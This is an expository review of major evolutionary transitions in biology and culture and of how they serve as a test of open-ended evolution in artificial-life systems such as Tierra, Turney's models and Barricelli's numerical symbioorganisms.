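# Major evolutionary transitions as a test of open-ended evolution in artificial systems

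## Major transitions and open-ended evolution

A major evolutionary transition is a change in which units that once reproduced on their own come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, or in which a new medium of heredity appears. The first kind of change turned single cells into animals and plants, and free-living bacteria into mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea its standard form in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They proposed that a few such transitions explain how some lineages became so much more complex over 3.5 billion years.

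Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving populations in software, hardware or chemistry, took up the idea of major transitions because most of their systems stop producing anything new, while life on Earth has not. Before they stop, these systems often evolve quickly and sometimes in ways that surprise their makers. Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing fundamentally new kinds of organism. A system whose units combined into larger reproducing units, which then combined again, would be a very strong example.

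### Selection at more than one level

A population evolves by natural selection when its members vary, when offspring tend to resemble their parents, and when the inherited differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. These conditions are not specific to animals or plants. Genes and cells can meet them, and so can digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for space or processing time. Michod explains in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* that the conditions can also hold at several nested levels at once. The level of selection is the kind of unit (gene, cell, organism, group) whose differences in reproduction drive the change.

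In cancer, selection among the cells of an animal's body conflicts with selection among animals. The body is a population of cells, and mutations arise as those cells divide. If a mutation makes a gut cell ignore the signals that limit division, the cell's descendants soon outnumber their neighbours, but the animal sickens and leaves fewer young. Gut cells pass nothing to the animal's offspring, and the tumour dies with the animal.

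Conflicts of this kind do not always end with the death of the cheat, and a helpful trait can become rarer within every group yet more common in the whole population. Take two clumps of 100 cells, one with 80 cells that secrete a substance that feeds everybody and the other with 20. Secreting reduces a cell's own reproduction, so non-secretors always have more offspring than the secretors in their clump. Suppose each secretor has four offspring and each non-secretor five in the first clump, while in the second, where there is less food, they have one and two. Secretors fall from 80 to 76 per cent of the first clump and from 20 to 11 per cent of the second. But the first clump now has 420 cells and the second only 180, so secretors have risen from 50 to almost 57 per cent of the whole population.

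Michod writes this bookkeeping as an equation that the population geneticist George Price devised:

$$\Delta q = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_s, q_s)}{\bar{W}} + \frac{E(W_s\,\Delta q_s)}{\bar{W}}$$

Here $q$ is the frequency of the trait in the whole population, $q_s$ its frequency in group $s$, $W_s$ the average number of offspring per member of that group, and $\bar{W}$ the average for the whole population. The covariance term measures whether groups with more of the trait grow faster. The other term measures how the trait's frequency changes within groups. For the two clumps, these terms are +12 and −5.3 percentage points, respectively.

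Michod warns against reading the covariance term simply as "group selection", using an old example about deer. If a herd is split at random, some groups will by chance contain faster deer. Those groups survive better, so the covariance is positive even though the deer do nothing for one another. To address this, Michod uses counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have if it left its group. Early in a transition, a cell does well alone. As the transition proceeds, its fitness inside the group may stay high while its counterfactual fitness falls towards zero.

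Another limitation is that the clumps are only environments in which cells do well or badly, and a successful clump is one that yields many cells. Theorists distinguish this from selection among groups that leave different numbers of daughter groups. A transition to multicellular life has to move from the first kind of selection to the second. Michod's models suggest that this happens through changes in how the group develops. For instance, cells may police their neighbours, or the group may set apart a stock of cells early for reproduction (a germ line), so that cheats arising elsewhere in the body cannot pass into the next generation. Once such arrangements exist, the group's fitness is no longer the average fitness of its cells.

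### The lists of 1995 and 2015

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry named eight transitions. Twenty years later Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list to seven.

| 1995 list | 2015 list |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to populations of molecules in compartments | Protocells |
| Independent replicators to chromosomes | Now a late phase in the origin of protocells |
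| RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes | Genetic code and translation, together with the prokaryotic cell |
| Prokaryotes (bacteria and similar simple cells) to eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Eukaryotic cells |
| Asexual clones to sexual populations | No longer a separate transition |
| Not listed | Plastids |
| Single-celled protists to animals, plants and fungi | Multicellularity |
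| Solitary individuals to colonies with non-reproductive castes | Eusocial animal societies |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Societies with natural language |

Szathmáry dropped sex from the list because mating pairs, unlike the other units on it, do not become parts of anything larger or give birth to new pairs. He also thinks that sex arose more or less along with the eukaryotic cell and helped to maintain it, which makes it a phase of that transition. He now counts plastids, the organelles in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis, as a separate transition because they descend from cyanobacteria that a eukaryotic cell engulfed long after mitochondria were in place. Plastids also show that a transition can be recursive, since some eukaryotic cells later engulfed other eukaryotic cells and kept their plastids.

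Szathmáry merges entries because his method has changed. Following the biologist Andrew Bourke, he divides each transition into the formation of the larger unit, its maintenance, and its transformation by further evolution. Chromosomes, which link genes so that they are copied together, belong to the transformation of protocells. He also adds a class of limited transitions, which have the usual features but did not lead to a vast radiation of descendants. One example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestor independently took in a cyanobacterium about 60 million years ago.

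Both lists combine new kinds of individual with new ways of storing and passing on information, and critics have objected to this. Many biologists now count only the new kinds of individual. That leaves four cases, which *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* describes as largely undisputed: the protocell, the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity, and eusociality (the way of life of ants, termites and honeybees).

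### Kin, strangers and the test for a new individual

The biologist David Queller classified the transitions by whether the units that unite are related. In a fraternal transition they are close kin, as in bodies made of cells and colonies made of insects. In an egalitarian transition they are unrelated, as when an archaeal host and a bacterium became the eukaryotic cell. Biologists use the term symbiogenesis for the origin of a new kind of organism through a lasting union of unrelated organisms.

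The difference matters because kin and unrelated partners gain different things from joining and come into conflict over different things. Kin are alike, so at first they gain only from size, and division of labour, in which members perform different tasks, comes later. Unrelated partners bring different abilities from the start. Among kin, a member can give up reproduction altogether. Under William Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *r* the relatedness between them. A sterile skin cell, for example, shares its genes with the egg or sperm that carries them forward. In a lichen, as Szathmáry points out, no fungal cell can give rise to an algal cell, so each partner must go on reproducing, and a roughly fair share of reproduction for both limits conflict.

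West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a group to have become an individual. The first is mutual dependence, meaning that entities that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as part of the larger unit. The second is negligible conflict, meaning that there is so little competition within the group that a biologist can treat it as one organism adapted to maximise its own fitness.

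Many cooperative species fail this test. Slime moulds of the genus *Dictyostelium* fail both conditions. They live as single amoebae and gather into a fruiting body when they starve, but they can go for many generations without doing so, and cheats thrive among them. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites pass, as does *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, together with its host. Humans fail both conditions, although human societies are the last entry on the 1995 list.

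West and colleagues conclude from the evolutionary record that the way a group forms largely determines how far it can progress towards a major transition. Every lineage that became permanently multicellular did so by daughter cells staying together after division, which makes the group a clone. Groups that form when separate cells come together, as in slime moulds, have only ever evolved part-time multicellularity. Eusociality likewise arose only where offspring stayed to help a parent that was asexual or had mated with a single partner for life, so that a helper was as closely related to its siblings as to its own young. In such closely related groups, members can become so specialised that they lose the ability to do anything else. Most mutual dependence seems to arise this way, though West and colleagues admit that almost nobody has studied why particular abilities disappear.

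West and colleagues ask only whether conflict within the group is small enough to ignore and whether breaking up the group would prevent replication. Neither condition is absolute. Somatic mutations still put some cells in conflict with the body, as in cancer, and some parasites have lost their mitochondria altogether.

Rose and Hammerschmidt, in *What do we mean by multicellularity?*, place the start of individuality earlier than West and colleagues do. They distinguish multicellular groups, in which cells cooperate; multicellular individuals, which are groups that reproduce and so can evolve by natural selection; and multicellular organisms, whose cells can no longer live alone. By these definitions, snowflake yeast, which grows in branching clusters that reproduce as clusters, is an individual but not yet an organism. The distinction is useful for artificial systems because a simulation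 may have groups that reproduce but whose cells can still live alone.

### Tierra, and why variety was not enough

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built the digital world that made open-endedness a practical problem. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Its stated goal is a digital parallel to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 600 million years ago.

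Ray's system, Tierra, is a virtual computer whose memory, which he called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. The soup contains programs written in a purpose-made machine language of only 32 instructions, small enough that a random change has a fair chance of leaving a working program. Each program uses its slices of processor time to copy itself into another part of the soup. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long. Its descendants varied through copying errors and competed for processor time and memory. He set no goal or measure of merit, so a program was fit if it left copies.

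Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports tens of thousands of self-replicating genotypes. Some were parasites, short programs that had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead. Hosts became immune, and new parasites evolved that got round the immunity. Hyper-parasites then appeared that used the parasites' processors to copy their own code, driving the parasites extinct. Selection also favoured shorter programs. The University of Delaware Messenger describes a creature of 22 instructions that reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

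One episode looks much like the start of a transition. Once the hyper-parasites had the soup to themselves, some evolved into forms that could replicate only among neighbours of their own kind, with which they passed control of execution back and forth. Cheats soon evolved that placed themselves between the cooperating programs and seized control just long enough to make the others copy the cheats' genomes, according to an account in the archive of the festival Ars Electronica. The episode therefore involved a kind of mutual dependence and considerable conflict, but no larger reproducer formed. Each program still copied its own genome, and no aggregation produced daughter aggregations.

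Every Tierra run eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were selectively neutral, with different code but no better or worse at leaving copies. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured a program's complexity, roughly how much of its code matters to its behaviour, by estimating how many other sequences would behave in the same way. He ran Tierra with processor time in proportion to program length so that longer programs would not be at a disadvantage. Over six billion executed instructions, programs grew from 80 to as many as 526 instructions, but complexity did not rise. The 80-instruction ancestor scored about 70, while a 397-instruction program that appeared late in the run scored about 34, which means most of its code did not affect its behaviour.

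This was one run, and not an especially long one, as Standish says. But it fits what he reports as the common view, that programs in Tierra and in Avida, a similar later system, adapt quickly to a rather simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. Ray's later work included digital organisms with many cells. In *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* (Thearling and Ray, 1994), natural selection produced programs that did more and more of their work in parallel. However, the "cells" were processors running parts of one program and had never been organisms that reproduced alone.

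### The York hallmarks

By the 2010s there were many candidate systems and no agreed way to judge them. A workshop at the European Conference on Artificial Life in York in July 2015 tried to resolve this, and *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) reports the result. The participants concluded that there is more than one kind of open-ended evolution. They also distinguished its hallmarks from its mechanisms. Hallmarks are the observable behaviour by which one recognises it, such as an endless run of new adaptations. Mechanisms are the hypothesised causes of that behaviour, which might include a large population.

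Their hallmarks fall under two headings. Under ongoing adaptive novelty come

- the ongoing generation of new adaptations,
- the ongoing generation of new kinds of entity,
- ongoing major transitions,
- the ongoing evolution of evolvability, which is the capacity to evolve.

Ongoing growth of complexity includes growth in the complexity of entities, judged by the most complex one rather than the average, and of their interactions. For example, a food web can become more complex while its species stay much the same.

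Some hallmarks of open-ended evolution are easy to satisfy in an uninteresting way. Alastair Channon, one of the participants, observed that if an environment rewards longer strings of bits, evolution will keep producing longer strings forever, and each will technically be a new adaptation. Major transitions are much harder to produce by accident, and two other speakers, Guillaume Beslon and David Ackley, considered them the most important aspect of open-endedness. The computer scientist Peter Turney later chose the same hallmark for his own theory. Some participants suspected that major transitions need a fundamentally new mechanism, beyond natural selection as biologists now understand it.

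For Taylor and colleagues, a major transition requires a new population of wholes that reproduce and adapt, so physical assembly alone does not satisfy the hallmark. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues had built a model in which simple programmed elements formed larger structures, which in turn formed still larger ones. Nothing in the model reproduced, so nothing at these two new levels could evolve.

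Open-ended evolution also requires more than one transition, just as it requires more than one new adaptation, although Taylor and colleagues add that documenting even one transition in an artificial system would be a significant achievement. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that the transitions on Earth could easily not have happened and that there may be no more of them. Ongoing transitions also face a limit, because each one produces larger individuals that need more resources, so there are fewer of them. In the extreme case Ackley described, the population is a single individual that lives for ever. He therefore proposed a requirement of indefinite scalability: whenever a system reaches its limit, adding memory or space should allow it to go further without substantial redesign. No finite set of experiments can prove that a system will always do so, but researchers can report how far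 it went and how much room it had.

### Four questions for an artificial system

The biological criteria and the York hallmarks do not settle how much of the result existed before evolution began, an issue that hardly arises in nature. Together they give four questions to ask about any simulation in which a transition is supposed to have happened.

1. Could the lower units reproduce alone before, and can they still? If they never could, nothing has lost its independence, as with the processors in Thearling and Ray's programs. If they still can, the group may be an individual in Rose and Hammerschmidt's sense, but it falls short of mutual dependence.

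2. Does the group reproduce, with offspring that resemble it? A clump that gets bigger because its cells divide has grown. To evolve as a unit it must leave other clumps, and the differences between clumps must carry over to them.

3. Which of the group's boundary, its reproduction and the joining of its parts did the programmer supply? Every system starts with something. Ray wrote the ancestor of all Tierran programs, and the operating system gave each program a block of memory in which no other could write, a ready-made cell membrane. The copying, on the other hand, was the programs' own work, and Ray insisted on this, since a simulator that copies its organisms for them must also decide in advance how selection works.

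4. Has the system gone on to add a further level? On Earth genes came together in cells, simple cells in eukaryotic cells, eukaryotic cells in animals, and some of those animals in colonies.

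## Turney's five conditions, applied to fifteen transitions

Participants in the York workshop could list the hallmarks of open-ended evolution, but they did not agree on what produces it. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, still found more agreement about the hallmarks than about the requirements. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, tried to find the requirements for a single hallmark, major transitions. He asked what an evolving system must have for them to be possible, then checked his answer against fifteen transitions: seven from biology, seven from the history of human societies, and the origin of language, which he places between the two. His paper is the fullest statement of major transitions as a test of open-endedness.

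### Why he chose transitions

Turney starts from the idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden that natural selection is an algorithm for finding creative solutions to difficult problems. If they are right, engineers should be able to run it on a computer and keep getting solutions. Simulations stall instead, so he needed a sign of open-endedness to study in systems that don't stall.

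Turney gives three reasons for picking transitions. People got the idea of open-endedness from life and culture, so the great changes in life and culture are a sensible place to learn what it takes. Transitions are also relatively clear, whereas nobody agrees on how to define or measure novelty and complexity. Finally, a researcher who starts from an abstract measure may end up with conditions that are interesting in theory but irrelevant to how anything evolved.

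The claim about clarity holds better for Earth's history than for simulations. Biologists identified the transitions on Earth long after they happened, with living descendants to examine, and still disagree about what belongs on the list. A researcher watching a simulation has to detect a transition in a stream of data. According to *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (2025), finding a general-purpose method for this remains a major unsolved problem.

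### The five conditions

Turney looks for general conditions that make a transition possible, not a recipe or conditions that make one probable. His basic unit is the holon, a word the writer Arthur Koestler coined for anything that is both a whole and a part. A cell is a whole made of organelles and also a part of an animal. In culture, holons include tools, languages, families, companies and governments. Turney then gives five conditions that an evolving system must meet.

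1. **Reproduction.** A new holon comes from one parent, with the same parts and sub-parts, or from several similar parents, whose traits it blends. In culture there can be more than two parents. Reproduction does not change the number of levels of parts within parts.
2. **Fission and fusion.** In fission a holon divides into component parts and ceases to exist. In fusion two or more holons combine into a new one, become its parts, and no longer exist independently. Either process can change the number of levels.
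3. **Differential fitness.** Heritable differences between holons lead to different numbers of offspring.
4. **Cooperation.** New mechanisms keep emerging that make the parts of a holon give up some of their own reproductive success for the sake of the whole.
5. **Heritable variation.** Offspring can inherit changed traits and lost or duplicated parts. They can also inherit changes in how holons reproduce, divide, fuse and enforce cooperation. When a fusion or a fission has produced a new holon, that fact must be heritable too.

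Turney compares his five conditions with the three standard conditions for natural selection as the philosopher Robert Brandon states them, which are variation, heredity and differential fitness. Brandon writes of members of a species, and Turney takes this to mean sexual populations with two fixed levels, individuals and species. On this reading, Brandon leaves out asexual reproduction, fission, fusion, cooperation and five of Turney's eight kinds of heritable variation.

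That is a strict reading, since biologists apply the same three conditions to bacteria, genes and groups without difficulty. The gap is narrower, because variation, heredity and differential fitness explain how a population of existing units changes, but not where a new kind of unit comes from. Fusion and cooperation are meant to fill that gap, which earlier lists of requirements had left open. Taylor and colleagues report one such list, which Tim Taylor presented at York. It requires individuals that reproduce reliably and can have more complex offspring, mutations that lead from one viable individual to another, a medium that allows practically unlimited diversity, and something that keeps evolution going. None of these requires individuals to combine.

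Participants at York disagreed about whether open-ended evolution needs new levels. Wolfgang Banzhaf argued that the possible combinations at any one level are finite, so novelty can be practically unlimited only if the number of levels grows. Nathaniel Virgo thought that larger search spaces, less trivial fitness functions, larger populations and more computer time might be enough. If Virgo is right, Turney's additions are requirements for major transitions but not for open-endedness in general.

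The additions are also somewhat circular, since "fusion plus cooperation" nearly restates the definition of a major transition. The conditions are more informative as a specification for someone building a system. For example, the cooperating programs in Tierra did not meet them because their partnership was not heritable.

### Chromosomes

Genes in modern cells sit together on chromosomes, but in the first protocells they were probably separate molecules. The spread of linkage is puzzling because copying two linked genes takes longer than copying either alone, so unlinked genes multiply faster within a protocell. Longer molecules are also more likely to degrade, according to *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*.

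Turney takes his answer from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry. Linked genes can outcompete unlinked ones if the protocell needs both genes to reproduce efficiently and contains only a few molecules. If a protocell has three copies each of genes A and B, and each molecule goes to a random daughter when the cell divides, a given daughter gets no copy of A with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5 per cent. The same holds for B, so about 23 per cent of daughters lack at least one gene. If the genes are instead on three chromosomes, each with one A and one B, only 12.5 per cent of daughters lack them. With twenty copies of each gene, the risk is about two in a million even without linkage, so linkage has almost no benefit.

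In Turney's terms, linking genes is a fusion, and it is heritable because a copy of a chromosome is also a chromosome. The mechanism of cooperation is the small number of molecules in the protocell, which ties each gene's fate to the other's. Turney concludes that chromosomes can evolve in any system that meets the five conditions. The argument is sound within its scope, and *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* (Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which chromosomes spread even when one with *n* genes took *n* times as long to copy.

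The chromosome example depends on protocells that already reproduce and compete. Without them, a gene that slowed its own copying by linking to another would lose to genes that copied faster. Chromosomes therefore show how an existing higher level of selection can bind parts more tightly, which fits Szathmáry's later decision to treat them as a late phase in the origin of protocells. A programmer who supplies the protocells in a simulation has already supplied the higher level of selection.

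### Eukaryotes

The transition to eukaryotes starts with two kinds of free-living prokaryote. One ends up inside the other and both survive, which Turney counts as fusion. Mitochondria and chloroplasts provide energy to the host, and the host provides key proteins in return. Over time, some of the captive bacterium's genes move into the host's genome. The bacterium then depends on proteins that only the host can make, so it cannot leave. Turney treats the exchange as cooperation, enforced by the movement of genes.

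This is the case that his conditions fit best. Organisms that had reproduced separately became one organism, the number of levels went up, and the mechanism that holds the parts together is known. (He treats chloroplasts as part of the same event, although the ancestors of plants acquired them much later.)

The weak point is the assumption that both partners gained. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* includes evidence that such partnerships can begin as exploitation, and treats a parasitic origin of mitochondria as a reasonable possibility. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) point out in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* that mitochondria seem to have arrived after many features of the eukaryotic cell were in place, and that eukaryotic cells have a reduced capacity for producing biomass. Nobody has shown that the partnership left either partner better off energetically.

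Lynch and colleagues also modelled what happens once two species depend on each other completely. Symbionts that take more from their host outcompete the others inside it, but hosts whose symbionts take less outcompete other hosts. The simulations had 1,000 to 10 million hosts, with 100 to 10,000 symbionts in each. Symbionts usually evolved to exploit their hosts, especially when they were numerous within a host or could move between hosts. Hosts evolved to exploit their symbionts in turn, and often ended up no better off than at the start. When symbionts passed only from parent host to offspring, the two species' interests could align, but only if the host population was large enough.

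These results show that two organisms can be inseparable without either giving up anything for the whole, which is fusion without cooperation in Turney's sense. A simulation in which two organisms become unable to live apart is therefore not enough to show that he is right about what holds them together. Because the model locks the partners together from the beginning, the results also do not show that a fused cell could have outcompeted unfused ones.

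### The domestication of plants

For culture, Turney relies on the sociologists Patrick Nolan and Gerhard Lenski, who classify societies by their subsistence technology. The earliest farmers, between about 10,000 and 8000 BC, cut and burned trees and shrubs and planted crops in the ash. After a few seasons the ash was exhausted, and they had to leave the land until the trees grew back.

As with chromosomes, the change seems at first to have left the parts worse off. Such farmers worked harder and had less freedom than hunter-gatherers. Nolan and Lenski attribute the switch to a decline in large game caused by environmental change and overhunting, to a growing population that needed more food, and to gradual improvement in the crops. Farming then let people live in larger and denser settlements, accumulate goods and trade. A reliable surplus let some of them become butchers, bead makers or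 tool makers.

Turney maps this transition onto his conditions in two ways. In one, fusion produces the larger society, and its specialised occupations are like the organs of a body. Specialists raise the society's fitness because they do their work better than generalists, and they have to cooperate because each relies on the others' skills. In the other, the fusion is a symbiosis between humans and plants, held together by stone tools and fire. The two mappings describe different wholes with different parts, and Turney does not choose between them.

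The archaeological record supports part of this account. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, estimated the size and degree of specialisation of the largest societies over the last 12,000 years to test whether humanity is itself going through a transition. Settlements in the Levant had grown to 100 or 200 people before farming, and populations there rose roughly another tenfold as it spread. Çatalhöyük in Anatolia had at least 3,500 inhabitants at its peak. But Carmel found no sign that specialisation increased in the Levant or eastern Anatolia during this period. The first elaborate division of labour, with more than ten distinct trades, appears in the city of Uruk in Mesopotamia about 5,800 years ago, more than 4,000 years after the first farmers.

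Carmel also thinks a small group of early farmers could probably still leave and found an independent society, as Polynesian settlers did on Easter Island as late as the twelfth or thirteenth century. There are no direct data, so he infers this from the farmers' lack of specialisation. If he is right, farming produced bigger societies for several thousand years without the interdependence that is supposed to have made them wholes.

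### The other twelve

The remaining biological cases come from the 1995 list. Turney treats a hypercycle, a ring of self-copying molecules in which each helps to make the next, as a fusion. A parasitic molecule can take help from the ring without giving any. Molecular compartments solve this problem because a parasite inside one dies out along with the molecules it exploits. For the change from RNA to DNA and protein, he follows the biologist Patrick Forterre's theory that a DNA virus infected a cell with an RNA genome and gradually took over the genome's functions. The infection is the fusion, and the virus cooperated at first because it needed the host to reproduce.

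Multicellular bodies are fusions of cells, in which chemical gradients direct growth and the immune system helps to remove cancers. Eusocial colonies are fusions of animals. Cooperative behaviour holds them together, and sterile workers reinforce the fusion in nests with many queens. Turney's conditions allow for sex, though it involves no fusion in his account.

Turney calls language a "super transition" because it connects biological evolution with cultural evolution. Chimpanzees can learn by imitation to fish for ants with sticks, but imitation can pass on only a limited range of behaviors. Language, like the genetic code, arranges a small set of units in sequences of any length, so there is no limit to what it can transmit. He regards it as a mechanism of cooperation that strengthened the fusion of individuals into hunter-gatherer societies.

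Seven cultural transitions follow, including the domestication of plants.

| Technology | Type of society | When | Fusion and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | Simple horticultural | 10,000–8000 BC | Larger societies of specialists; symbiosis of people and crops |
| Domestication of animals | Herding | About the same time | Larger societies of specialists; symbiosis of people and herds |
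| Copper and bronze | Advanced horticultural | About 4000 BC | Large societies with specialised trades and an administrative class |
| Plough | Simple agrarian | About 3000 BC | A food surplus that supports more complex organisation |
| Iron | Advanced agrarian | Common from about 1200 BC | Larger and more stratified societies |
| Fossil fuels | Industrial | England, about AD 1800 | Factories that depend on coal, steam engines and iron |
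| Information technology | Information | Digital storage overtook analogue in 2002 | More complexity and further levels of organisation |

### How far the fifteen cases support the conditions

Turney's definition of fusion fits egalitarian transitions well but fraternal ones badly, because it requires two or more holons to combine, and the cells of the first bodies and the insects of the first colonies had never been apart. An artificial system could therefore evolve bodies without being capable of fusion, if offspring could stay attached.

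In the cultural cases, "fusion" often means little more than that a society grew. A village that grows because more of its children survive has not combined with anything. Some societies did grow by joining, as when a single king first unified Egypt about 5,100 years ago, but Turney does not point to such mergers when he cites the plough or the smelting of iron. For information technology, his evidence is that computing capacity per head grew by 58 per cent a year between 1986 and 2007, with similar figures for storage and telecommunications. These figures measure quantity and do not show any units merging.

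A larger society is also not necessarily a new individual. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that societies typically do not reproduce as wholes, so there is no population of parent and offspring societies for selection to act on as it acts on organisms. He follows the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes selection for stability, for growth and for reproductive success. Only selection for reproductive success produces the complex adaptations of a true individual, and human societies probably evolve mostly by lasting and growing. McShea also objects that people belong to many overlapping groups, that they specialise mostly through behaviour they can reverse, and that there is little evidence of individual humans becoming simpler, as parts of a higher individual tend to do. Against Carmel, Nejad Kourki adds that a group does not gain the ability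 to reproduce just because its members cannot survive alone.

Turney could reply that his holons include technologies, and that writing, drawings and formulae make cultural changes heritable. That is true, but then the knowledge of how to make a plough is what reproduces, while the society that uses the plough is what gains a level. Language has the same difficulty. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, it fails the criterion that free-living entities become integrated into a higher-level individual. It does qualify as a new medium of heredity. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), who edited a collection of papers on whether humans are becoming parts of a higher individual, describe the idea as still largely speculative in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*.

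A broader problem is that none of the fifteen cases could have failed to meet the conditions. All of the transitions did happen, and somebody who knows the outcome can nearly always find something that joined and something that kept the parts cooperating. Sex doesn't even require that search, because Turney includes reproduction by several parents among the conditions and then finds that they allow it. He knew that Szathmáry had dropped sex from the list but kept it, reasoning that the more transitions his conditions could handle, the better. But handling more transitions is evidence for the conditions only if they could have excluded some.

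A proper test would include lineages that lacked one condition and made no transition, or that met all five and still made none. Taylor and colleagues had asked for such negative examples. Slime moulds are an obvious candidate, because their cells reproduce, vary, compete, join together and even die for one another, yet have not become permanent parts of a larger individual. Turney might answer that cheats thrive among them, so they don't cooperate well enough, but he would then need to say in advance how much cooperation is enough.

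Turney claims only that a transition is possible when his five conditions are met. He gives the example that a transition might be likely in a very large population but only possible in a population of arbitrary size. A simulation that met all five conditions and ran for a year without a transition would therefore not disprove his claim. Anyone with a finite computer needs to know how likely a transition is, and how large a population and how long a run it requires.

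Fission plays almost no part in any of the fifteen cases, as Turney acknowledges. He illustrates its importance with human migrations, religious organisations that split from older ones, and companies formed from subsidiaries, none of which is on his list. In biology, fission may matter most for keeping evolution going after a fusion. In the simulations of Szilágyi and colleagues, chromosomes that could not break became stuck with whatever combinations of genes they had reached.

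In 2018, as far as Turney knew, no existing simulation satisfied all five conditions. He proposed to build one, start it with a simplified model of the situation before a particular transition, and see whether it evolved into the situation after. Such an experiment could fail, unlike his historical comparison. How much a success would prove depends on what the programmer puts in, because a command that joins two organisms is enough to satisfy the fusion condition.

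Turney (2019), in *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life*, did write such a command, and by then he had a different list. To Brandon's three conditions he now added seven:

- fusion with cooperation,
- competition with other organisms,
- fitness that is relative to the rest of the population,
- a genome of unlimited size, because a limited one can describe only a limited number of organisms,
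- some exchange of genes,
- a distinction between genome and body,
- separate species.

The simulation includes fission, but the list of conditions does not. Turney wrote that the necessary and sufficient conditions for open-ended evolution were not yet known, and that some of his seven might prove unnecessary.

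## Self-replicators from numbers and random programs

Nils Aall Barricelli ran evolution on a computer 66 years before Turney. He wrote rules under which the smallest units could multiply only beside units unlike themselves, and checked whether lasting combinations would form without a joining command like the one Turney gave his organisms.

Barricelli was an Italian-Norwegian mathematical biologist who worked on the genetics of viruses. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*, the mathematician John von Neumann invited him to Princeton in 1953, where he used the computer von Neumann had built. Dyson, in *Barricelli's Universe*, dates one of Barricelli's runs to 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953 and says its random numbers came from a shuffled deck of playing cards. Barricelli published a paper in Italian in 1954, but few people in artificial life knew of it. Taylor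 and Bianchi (2026), in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, believe it to be the first publication on experiments in computational evolution and artificial life. Their English translation appeared in October 2026 as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*.

### Numbers that need company

Barricelli began by reasoning that most genes exist in only two forms, so selection acting on a single gene can only pick the better one. But 20 such genes bound together can make 2²⁰ combinations (more than a million). He therefore thought that mutation and selection could not explain complex organisms unless simple self-copying units had first joined. This version of the theory of symbiogenesis treats genes as the descendants of independent, virus-like organisms.

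Barricelli set out his test most fully in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962). The world is a row of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number, and each generation is a new row below the last. In a preliminary version, every number copied itself freely and collisions produced mutations. The fittest numbers would win but remain only numbers, so he changed the rules.

1. **Shift.** A number *n* moves *n* squares to the right in the next row, or to the left if it is negative. It leaves no copy behind.
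2. **Symbiosis.** If the square directly above its new position holds a different number *m*, then *n* puts another copy of itself *m* squares from where it started. If that copy also lies below a different number, *n* makes a further copy in the same way.
3. **Collision.** If two different numbers arrive in one square, the square stays empty. If two equal numbers arrive, one remains.

A 1 alone moves one square to the right in every generation and never multiplies. Two 1s side by side do the same, because they are the same number. But a 1 in square 0 and a −1 in square 1 do multiply. The 1 moves to square 1, below the −1, so it places a second copy one square to the left of its starting point, in square −1. The −1 moves to square 0, below the 1, and places a second copy in square 2, so there are now two pairs.

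| Generation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 1 | −1 | | |
| 1 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the next step, each of the four numbers produces two copies. Two squares each receive two copies of the same number, so the eight copies fill six squares and form three pairs. The row gains one pair per generation until it runs out of space.

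Barricelli called such a combination a symbioorganism. Larger symbioorganisms form by themselves. In one of his examples, a row containing only 5, 1 and −3 settled within a few generations into the repeating pattern 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty, which then spread.

Barricelli's mutation rules created new numbers from collisions. Under one rule, when two different numbers collide in a square below an empty one, the square where they collide receives a new number. Its size is the distance between the nearest numbers to the left and right of the empty square, and it is positive if those two numbers have the same sign and negative otherwise. The rule uses no random number generator, so the first row determines everything that follows.

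### Parasites, crossover and stagnation

Barricelli tossed coins to choose a first row of 1s, −1s and gaps, and got several different symbioorganisms within 100 generations. One of them, the pattern 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, empty, was a parasite. When it is alone, it loses its numbers one at a time until none remain. When it is placed beside the pair 1, −1, it reproduces normally and the pair gradually disappears.

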